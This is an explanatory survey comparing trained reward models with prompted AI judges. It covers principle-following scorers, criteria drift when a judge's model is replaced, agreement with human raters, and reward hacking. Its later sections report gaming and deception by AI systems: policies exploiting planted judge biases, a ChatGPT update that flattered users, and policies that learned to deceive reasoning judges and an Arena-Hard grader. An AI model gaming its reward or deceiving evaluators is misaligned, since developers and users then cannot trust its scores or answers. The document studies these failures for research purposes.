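A developer can also train a scorer once to follow written principles, then change its criteria by changing the text. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built such a generative reward model from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for testing. For each training example, four large language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked several answers by one principle. An algorithm then found a ranking that most of the four supported.

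RewardAnything learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. Agreement with the four models' ranking made up 85% of its reward, and well-formed output made up the rest. Large mistakes lowered the reward more than small ones. For example, if the correct scores were 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two answers lowered it more than swapping the bottom two.

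The test set, RABench, contains 1,002 rankings based on the 50 unused principles. The same four models produced the rankings, and two people checked each one. RewardAnything put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for the original Qwen3-8B. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, so the principles did affect the scores. The test favours GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything, though, because GPT-4.1 helped produce the correct answers and RewardAnything had learned from the same four models.

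In a case study, Yu and colleagues wrote one new principle with several ranked aims. A chatbot should refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones that merely sound harmful, and make its refusals gentle and constructive. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They collected no preference data and didn't retrain RewardAnything, but they still had to train the chatbot itself to change its behaviour. The new chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original, still refused most unsafe ones, and more often offered an alternative. It also did better than a chatbot trained the same way against an ordinary Skywork reward model. The study covers only one principle and one small model, and GPT-4.1 judged the general quality of the answers.

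RewardAnything's principles came from researchers, and its labels from AI models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, extracted both from comments that people had written about answers. They started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three comments per answer, and processed them in four steps:

1. A language model reads a comment and lists the principles it mentions, such as "code readability". For each, it records whether the answer satisfies the principle (yes, no or partially) and quotes the supporting words.
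2. A program discards a principle if the quotation doesn't match the comment.
3. The researchers remove "partially" labels, because people disagree about what they mean, and "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict.
4. They keep a principle only if every other person who commented on the answer mentioned something similar.

The last step removed the most principles. Overall, the process reduced about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted labels. The strict filter protects against misreadings and individual quirks, but it also removes sound criteria that only one person mentioned.

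Wang and colleagues then trained a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The score is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Suppose the model judges a long, complete answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for conciseness and 0.8 for completeness, with the rest on "No". The scores are then −0.85 and 1.39. A developer can switch from one principle to the other without retraining, and each score takes less than a tenth of a second. But to give conciseness less weight without ignoring it, the developer still has to decide how to combine the two scores.

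The researchers tested the model on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers in which three people agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other didn't. It scored 91.6%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can't read a principle, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. The answer that satisfied the principle was therefore probably also the better answer overall in most pairs, which makes PrincipleBench a weak test of whether a model follows principles. An experiment on *JudgeBench* is more convincing. The model's score fell from 76.3% to 70.9% when the researchers gave it the same principle, accuracy of information, for every question, so the choice of principle did affect the results.

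They also retested RewardAnything, which scored 73.5% on PrincipleBench and 62.6% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, it picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Their own reasoning version scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. They suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code focus on correctness even when the principle is about something else.

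### Changing the weights instead of the words

The sentence about completeness specifies how to rank two criteria, but how it is applied still depends on the judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence. It separates perception, meaning which answer the judge rates higher on a quality, from prioritisation, meaning how much that quality counts towards the verdict.

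In one study, 21 judge models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. Excluding two models with a severe order bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed about individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific. Agreement was much lower on some important qualities, including factual accuracy, at 64.2%. Different priorities therefore explain much of the disagreement between judges, but not all of it.

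To estimate a judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fit the formula

P(A wins) = sigmoid( b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … )

Each d records which answer has more of one quality, each w is that quality's weight, and b is a constant. Suppose A is more complete (d = +1), B is shorter (d = −1 for brevity), and b is 0. With weights of 0.6 for completeness and 1.0 for brevity, A wins with probability sigmoid(−0.4), or 0.40. If the developer changes the weights to 1.0 and 0.4, the judge's d values stay the same, but the probability rises to sigmoid(0.6), or 0.65.

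In the experiments, the researchers learned new weights from labelled pairs, separately for each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with the labels on unused pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. On four judges they also compared this with fine-tuning, which trains the judge model itself on the labels. The table gives agreement with the labels, using either 256 labelled pairs per dataset or all of them:

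| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 pairs | New weights, 256 pairs | Fine-tuned, all pairs | New weights, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

New weights worked better when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges when labels were plentiful. Cao and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of weights can't capture trade-offs that depend on the question. For example, a medical question may call for more completeness than a request for a slogan.

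They also wrote the six most important qualities into a rubric and gave it to the judge. On Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the labels rose by three points, but the priorities implied by the judge's verdicts moved slightly further from the target. A rubric can therefore improve verdicts without producing the priorities its author intended. The weights are easier to control, but using them takes more computation because the judge has to compare every pair on every quality in both orders. The experiments also did not test weights that a person had set by hand, as in the brevity example. Because qualities such as completeness and detail overlap, raising the weight on one may also reward others.

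### When the model behind the judge changes

A developer can also change a judge's criteria without meaning to, by replacing its model with a newer version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three such replacements on research proposals based on machine learning papers, keeping the prompt the same.

| Replacement | Average mark | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Main effect |
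|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | More lenient on weak and strong proposals alike |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | Lower marks for weak proposals, higher marks for strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher by 0.45 standard deviations | 59% | The same mark for 93% of proposals |

Some of this turnover is noise, since the old versions also gave different results when run again. Turnover was higher with the new versions than in these reruns, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma therefore shows the clearest change in order, even though its average mark barely moved. The new Mistral version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments would have missed the problem. The old and new versions' marks still differed when both were given identical facts about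 the proposals.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before replacing one version with another. The developer runs both versions on a small set of proposals, some of known quality. If most of the new marks are identical, or the new version can barely tell good proposals from bad, the developer should not use it. If the ranking of the proposals has changed more than it does between reruns, the developer should score everything again or keep the old version. If the marks are only higher or lower overall, the developer can adjust them.

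They set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them on the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was a stricter judge and that an adjustment was needed, but it understated the size of the change. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 12.5% of proposals in the small set and 33% in the full collection, and the adjustment reduced the latter only to 19%.

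An average can also hide changes in individual outcomes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average score moved by only 0.18 points out of 100, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a rerun. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges on four datasets and found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

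### A frozen reward model goes out of date

A developer who keeps a reward model's weights avoids this kind of drift, because the same answer always gets essentially the same score. But the model can still become outdated as the answers and users change. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, scored 0.725 on comparisons from that month's batch, where 0.5 is chance, but between 0.56 and 0.58 on the next three batches. A successor trained on all the data up to December scored 0.742 on both the September and December batches, so retraining didn't worsen performance on the older comparisons. Nie and colleagues changed their questions to labelers over time, and the chatbot and its users' conversations changed too, so we can't tell from these figures which change made the first model outdated.

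A developer may need to retrain a judge even to keep its criteria the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained generative reward models to tell correct answers to competition-style maths problems from incorrect ones, using answers from older, weaker language models. All of these judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy on the older ones. The criterion was correctness throughout, and only the answers had changed.

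### Who may edit the criteria?

An AI judge's prompt is a short text, so a doctor or a lawyer who has never trained a model can find a bad criterion and suggest a better one. But one engineer can just as easily change the standard for every later score without anyone's approval. If the developer keeps only the current prompt, nobody can tell afterwards that the standard changed.

*Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this kind of silent change. The researchers keep the judge model and the 0-to-4 scale but replace the prompt with one that tells the judge to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Anyone who saw only the falling scores could easily blame the chatbot. The researchers store both prompts in a versioned registry, where a reader can find the stricter wording.

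A developer needs to record more than the prompt. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software entered "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't save the judges' original replies, so they can't say how much of the gain came from debate. For the edit about completeness, a useful record would include the old and new sentences, the reason for the change, who approved it, the exact model version and settings, the rule for unreadable verdicts, and the results on the test pairs.

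Reward models are harder to change casually than prompts, since a change takes labelers, data and a training run. Their versions are also harder to compare, because they differ in billions of numbers rather than in a sentence that anyone can read. Meta names each reward model after the date of its newest data, which identifies the comparisons it was trained on. To recover the intended criteria, a developer would also have to keep each version of the labelers' instructions.

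A developer's published rules belong in this record only if the developer explains how the text of the rules reaches the scorer. Bai and colleagues explained this for Constitutional AI, whose principles went directly into the feedback model's prompt. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether an edit to the published rules changed the labelers' instructions, a judge's prompt or nothing.

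## Which agrees better with people?

Neither type agrees better with people in every case. A trained reward model usually does better when it was trained on the same kind of judgments that the test contains, especially if nobody can put the criterion into words. On unfamiliar material this advantage often disappears, and a strong prompted judge with detailed criteria can do better.

### How researchers measure agreement

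The standard test uses human comparisons that the scorer has never seen. The scorer's accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which it makes the same choice as the person. Choosing at random would give an accuracy of about 50%.

No scorer can agree with people 100% of the time, because people disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people comparing summaries of Reddit posts agree 73% to 77% of the time. If the figure is 75%, a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen person between 75% and 85% of the time. The rate would be 75% if people were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if opinion divided 85 to 15 on every pair, since two random people would then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. A scorer can therefore match people more often than they match each other without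 using any information they lack.

The measured agreement also depends on which pairs are counted. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, matched people's choices between summaries 78% of the time when prompted as a judge. But Lee and colleagues counted only pairs on which the human labeler had been confident, which leaves out pairs that were hard to judge.

A scorer can often agree with people without using their criteria. Suppose people always pick the more accurate of two answers, and that answer is also the longer one in 80 pairs out of 100. A scorer that only measures length would agree with them 80% of the time. Low agreement doesn't prove that the criteria differ, because raters who scored the same three criteria in the substitution test on MultiPref still often favoured different answers.

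### Google's early comparison

Lee and colleagues tested small reward models, built from PaLM 2 XS, and the much larger PaLM 2 L as a prompted judge. Some of the reward models learned from human choices and others from PaLM 2 L's. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with people:

| Task | Small reward model, human labels | Small reward model, AI labels | Large prompted judge, best prompt |
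|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The small reward model trained on human judgments beat the large prompted judge by about seven points on helpfulness and tied with it on harmlessness. The near tie on summaries overstates the judge's agreement with people, because only the judge's test left out close calls, which made it easier. The judge was also scored on a different sample of pairs, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence that either one is better.

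The same study includes a result that favours prompting. Lee and colleagues trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge for both. One policy was trained on scores from a reward model, which had learned from the judge's choices between pairs of summaries. The other was trained on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave directly. Human raters preferred the reward-model policy to the starting model 68% of the time, and the direct-score policy to the starting model 74% of the time. When raters compared the two policies side by side, they chose the direct-score policy 60% of the time. Some of the advantage over the starting model came from longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the three figures were 59%, 65% and 56% respectively.

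Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because nothing was lost in copying the judge's preferences into a reward model, and because the judge didn't go out of date as the policy changed. The experiment is often relevant to developers who already rely on AI labels. All the feedback came from the same AI model, so the experiment does not compare prompting with training on human choices.

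### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A fairer comparison would start every scorer from the same language model, as Mahan and colleagues did in 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted it as a judge, trained it as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and trained it as a generative reward model that reasons before giving its verdict. They ran the experiment twice, training once on UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions, and once on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They tested each scorer on pairs from the same collection that were not used in training, and on RewardBench.

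| Scorer | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after training on UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning questions, after training on UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 73–74% | below 79% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Generative reward model with reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Prompted judge with reasoning | 67.8% | 75–78% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The ordinary reward model was best or tied for best on familiar pairs. But after training on UltraInteract, it did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, though both datasets concern reasoning. It had presumably learned something peculiar to the UltraInteract answers. The generative reward model beat the prompted judge on these questions by about 11 points, compared with 21 on the familiar pairs. On RewardBench's other questions, which were further from the maths and code it had trained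 on, the generative model scored 75.0%, slightly below the prompted judge's 78.0%.

These results measure how well training carries over to new material more than they measure agreement with people. An AI judge produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so a scorer that matches them is matching another model's judgments.

### Creative writing

In many tests, one answer contains a factual error or misses an instruction, which makes the choice easier. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test without such clues. It covers 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, for factual inconsistencies or for ignoring the task. Eleven trained evaluators then scored the writing from 0 to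 3, giving 3 to original, stylish work fit to publish.

The test included a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed which text was better, the marks differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. Length was only loosely controlled. Among English texts, the standard deviation of length was about 1,802 for winners and 593 for losers, so the very long texts were probably mostly winners.

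| Type of scorer | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest, by model and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Prompted judge | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The average of about 65% covers all three generative models in both languages, as the averages for the other types do. The 52.7% for ordinary reward models is a little uncertain, because two of the four have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

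The paper's results cast doubt on its claim that generative reward models succeed because they reason before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored only 48.1% in English as a prompted judge. The two generative reward models other than RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B also reason, but they scored between 50% and 63%. Something else about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps its training data, must explain its lead.

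Results also varied widely by genre. The 14 prompted judges averaged 65% on English poetry and 32% on English scripts, and 13 of them scored below half on scripts. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of them apparently tended to prefer the scripts that the human evaluators rejected. The samples are small, though, with about 25 poems and 23 scripts. In Chinese poetry, one ordinary reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, but almost all the scores there are multiples of one eleventh, so the two models probably got 2 and 9 pairs right out of 11.

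By comparison, Ying and colleagues put reward models' accuracy at 95% on the parts of RewardBench that test safety, facts or following instructions. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can recognise good prose. The judges in the writing test were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Human-like conversation

It is hard to define what makes a chat message sound human, but easy to label messages when their authors are known. To build a companion chatbot at NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained generative reward models on messages by human annotators and by language models, with the true author as the label.

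The trained models correctly identified the author of about 90% of the messages not used in training. With prompting alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and a Claude Sonnet model 51%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading chatbots do badly at this task because their developers train them to be helpful and harmless, not to sound human. Some of the trained models' advantage may come from being trained on data from the same annotators and chatbots.

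The team's second task, picking the more empathetic of two replies, had a different outcome. One test used conversations and labels from the same annotators as the training data. Another used replies from Kimi-K2, a language model whose style was new to the trained scorers.

| Scorer | Familiar replies | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, an ordinary reward model trained on the team's data | 98.0% | 78.3% |
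| The team's larger generative reward model | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| The team's smaller generative reward model | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |

All three trained models lost 20 to 30 points on the unfamiliar replies, while the prompted judge lost none. Gemini and the generative models faced a stricter test than WorldPM, since they had to pick the right reply in both orders. Gemini also had an advantage, though, because it had written and graded the replies in the training data. Human labelers then checked this data, but the labels may still partly reflect how Gemini grades empathy.

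Gemini's accuracy depended on a prompt thousands of tokens long, which Zhang and colleagues wrote with expert psychologists. When they shortened it, accuracy fell sharply. A prompted judge could apply a standard of empathy to new material, but only after experts had spelled out that standard at length. The team decided that such a prompt was too slow and expensive for training, where the judge has to score thousands of replies.

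### Websites

Newer judges have narrowed the gap on at least one task that depends on taste. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,858 votes from July 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare the work of anonymous AI models. Users asked two models to build a website, tried both results for one to ten minutes, and voted for the better one. The researchers removed ties and websites that didn't build.

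They trained a reward model from Qwen-3.5-9B on 20,160 earlier votes, so the test included websites by newer and more capable models than the training data did. They compared it with two inexpensive general models prompted as judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna. Some versions of the test supplied only the code, while others added a recording of an AI agent using the website for up to 30 steps, such as clicking buttons or typing.

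With code alone, the reward model agreed with voters 68.2% of the time and Gemini 65.6%. With recordings of the website in use, Gemini reached 69.1%, the best result for a prompted judge, and the reward model reached 70.2% or 70.8% (the paper gives both figures). The reward model's lead was then between one and two points, and chance alone can move a result on this many votes by about one point either way. The recordings raised Gemini's agreement by 3.5 points, more than the gap between it and the reward model. GPT 5.6 Luna did not measurably improve with the recordings.

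A developer who wants better agreement with users may therefore benefit from first checking what information the scorer receives. Someone voting on a game notices when the animation freezes, but neither type of scorer can easily detect this from the code. Each pair of websites has only one vote, so the study can't show how often a second user would have agreed, or how close 70% is to the best possible score.

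### When the more accurate scorer trains a worse model

A scorer that clearly agrees better with people may still not be the better one for training. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summaries on AI labels from different prompts. The models agreed with people 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, but human raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels, but raters found 88% of the replies from its policy harmless, compared with 76% for the other policy.

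Zhang and colleagues had a similar experience with human-like messages. One of their trained models was given only the message, and the other was also given the conversation before it. The message-only model was slightly more accurate on ordinary messages and far better, at 90.6% against 31.3%, on a hard set of messages that a prompted judge had gotten wrong. But it couldn't assess whether a reply made sense in context, so the team used the other model.

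The choice of data can also favour one goal over the other. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing which two answers to put in a preference dataset. They trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench. They also trained a policy directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and tested it on maths, instruction following, factual questions and general chat.

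| How the two answers were chosen | Policy's average gain over its starting score of 0.506 | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One from a small Qwen model, one from a large Qwen model | +0.137 | 0.390 |
| At random from 30 models | +0.046 | 0.568 |
| For the largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | 0.629 |

The Qwen pairs produced the best policy and the worst reward model. The dataset always labels the larger model's answer as better, and Melikidze and colleagues think that answers from only two models are too alike to teach a reward model about answers in general. Picking pairs for a large difference in quality worked well for both, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between a good policy and a good reward model. Most of the Qwen pairs' lead over that method came from the maths, instruction and chat tests. The experiment shows that a reward model's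 benchmark score can't replace a test of the policy. However, AI models supplied all the labels except those fixed by the size of the Qwen model, and the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people.

### Which scorer for which criterion?

These results depend more on whether a scorer has learned the particular judgment being tested than on which type of scorer it is. The trained models that did well on websites and human-like messages had learned from the same kind of labels used in the test. The ordinary reward models in the writing test had learned from other preference data, which barely helped them match the evaluators' taste.

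A prompted judge is a reasonable first choice for a criterion that people can state and that applies widely, such as avoiding harmful advice. In Google's early test, it did about as well as a reward model trained on human labels, and a developer can use it on new material without collecting more comparisons. A stated criterion may also be specific to one organization, such as a bank's rule about what its chatbot may say on mortgages. The developer can put that rule in the prompt, since a general model can't be expected to have learned it.

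Training a reward model is most useful when a criterion is tacit and specific to one setting, such as what one chatbot's users find natural. The trained model keeps its advantage only while the answers it scores resemble its training data, so the developer has to keep collecting labels. Tacit criteria that are meant to apply everywhere, such as good writing, remain the hardest to score. One generative reward model did well on them, but most scorers of every type were close to chance, and their accuracy in one genre poorly predicted their accuracy in another. A developer who can't state the criterion needs some human comparisons in any case, if only to find out which scorer to trust.

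## What happens to the criteria when a model is trained against them?

Training a policy against a scorer magnifies the scorer's errors. Scores and quality usually rise together at first, but later the scores may keep rising while quality stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking, and it affects both trained reward models and AI judges. A better judge delays or reduces it, but even training against a judge that applies every written criterion correctly can make the model worse if the criteria leave out something important.

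### How a small error grows

Suppose a scorer is right about every answer, except that it gives two extra points for unearned praise. Before training, one answer in 100 contains such praise, so the average error is 0.02 points and a test on ordinary answers would barely detect it. Reinforcement learning then makes such praise more common. Under the formula from Ouyang and colleagues, with its penalty for straying, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the outcome depends on β, the size of the penalty:

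| | Answers with unearned praise | Average error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.02 |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 36% | 0.71 |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 97% | 1.94 |

The scorer still overrates flattery by two points, as it did before. Only the share of flattering answers has changed.

Policies also start to write answers unlike any the scorer's developer tested, and the scorer may be badly wrong about those. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

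In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this under controlled conditions by planting known errors in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had one of four traits, which were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each trait on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

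Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and it began sooner when the trait was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the instruction runs, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because training that rewards good answers also rewards whatever tends to accompany them, much as reward models come to overvalue jargon.

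A planted error can make the trained model worse than the untrained one. On HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by clinicians, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted error, but lowered it to 36.1 with the planted bonus for self-praise.

### How far can a policy safely go?

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

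They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy's weights alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the large model's score rose, peaked and then declined, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the formula

score = d · (a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original policy's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀), the same logarithm that appears in the penalty for straying. The number a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4. Picking the best of about 1,400 answers would reach that peak. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces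 the second d in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random noise alone can't explain the decline. If a score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, then each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become more unusual.

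Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't improve its score at any given distance. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

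They couldn't find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove, in a simplified model, that the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer risks hacking by allowing more divergence than the data support, and wastes data by allowing less. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer can justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. In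 experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights, the results closely matched the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm growth.

Both studies use ordinary reward models and replace people with a larger reward model. They show how the smaller models diverge from the larger one, but not how the larger one diverges from people.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

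On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. During training the policy writes new answers that no user has rated, so the signal presumably came from a model trained to predict ratings, though OpenAI doesn't describe it. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding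 sycophancy in check".

A modest change in weights can reverse what training rewards. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on predicted ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.2 points lower. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the policy towards flattery.

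OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. The update did well on the general tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial couldn't have settled whether the model was too sycophantic, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

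OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, but it is a rare public description of a learned signal going wrong in a very widely used product. A later, mostly harmless case lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI attributes the habit, which had not shown up as a drop in test scores, to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

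### Does reasoning protect a judge?

A judge that reasons before it scores might detect tricks that a faster scorer would miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao's. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The policies were three small chatbots.

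Every policy eventually earned nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained it. When a non-reasoning judge trained the policy, the reference judge's scores for it rose and then fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. Larger judges, up to 14 billion weights, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for straying didn't prevent it either.

When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion weights, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering well. They inspected more than 100 answers from one policy, and all of them used the same strategy. Warning against the strategy in the reference judge's prompt didn't help.

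The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a rival's. One deceptive policy, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the test's creative writing questions, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to deceive.

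Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers barely predicted any of this. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught by imitation | 85.10 | Fell |
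| 4B, reasoning, taught by imitation | 85.94 | Rose, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by imitation | 89.34 | Rose, through deception |

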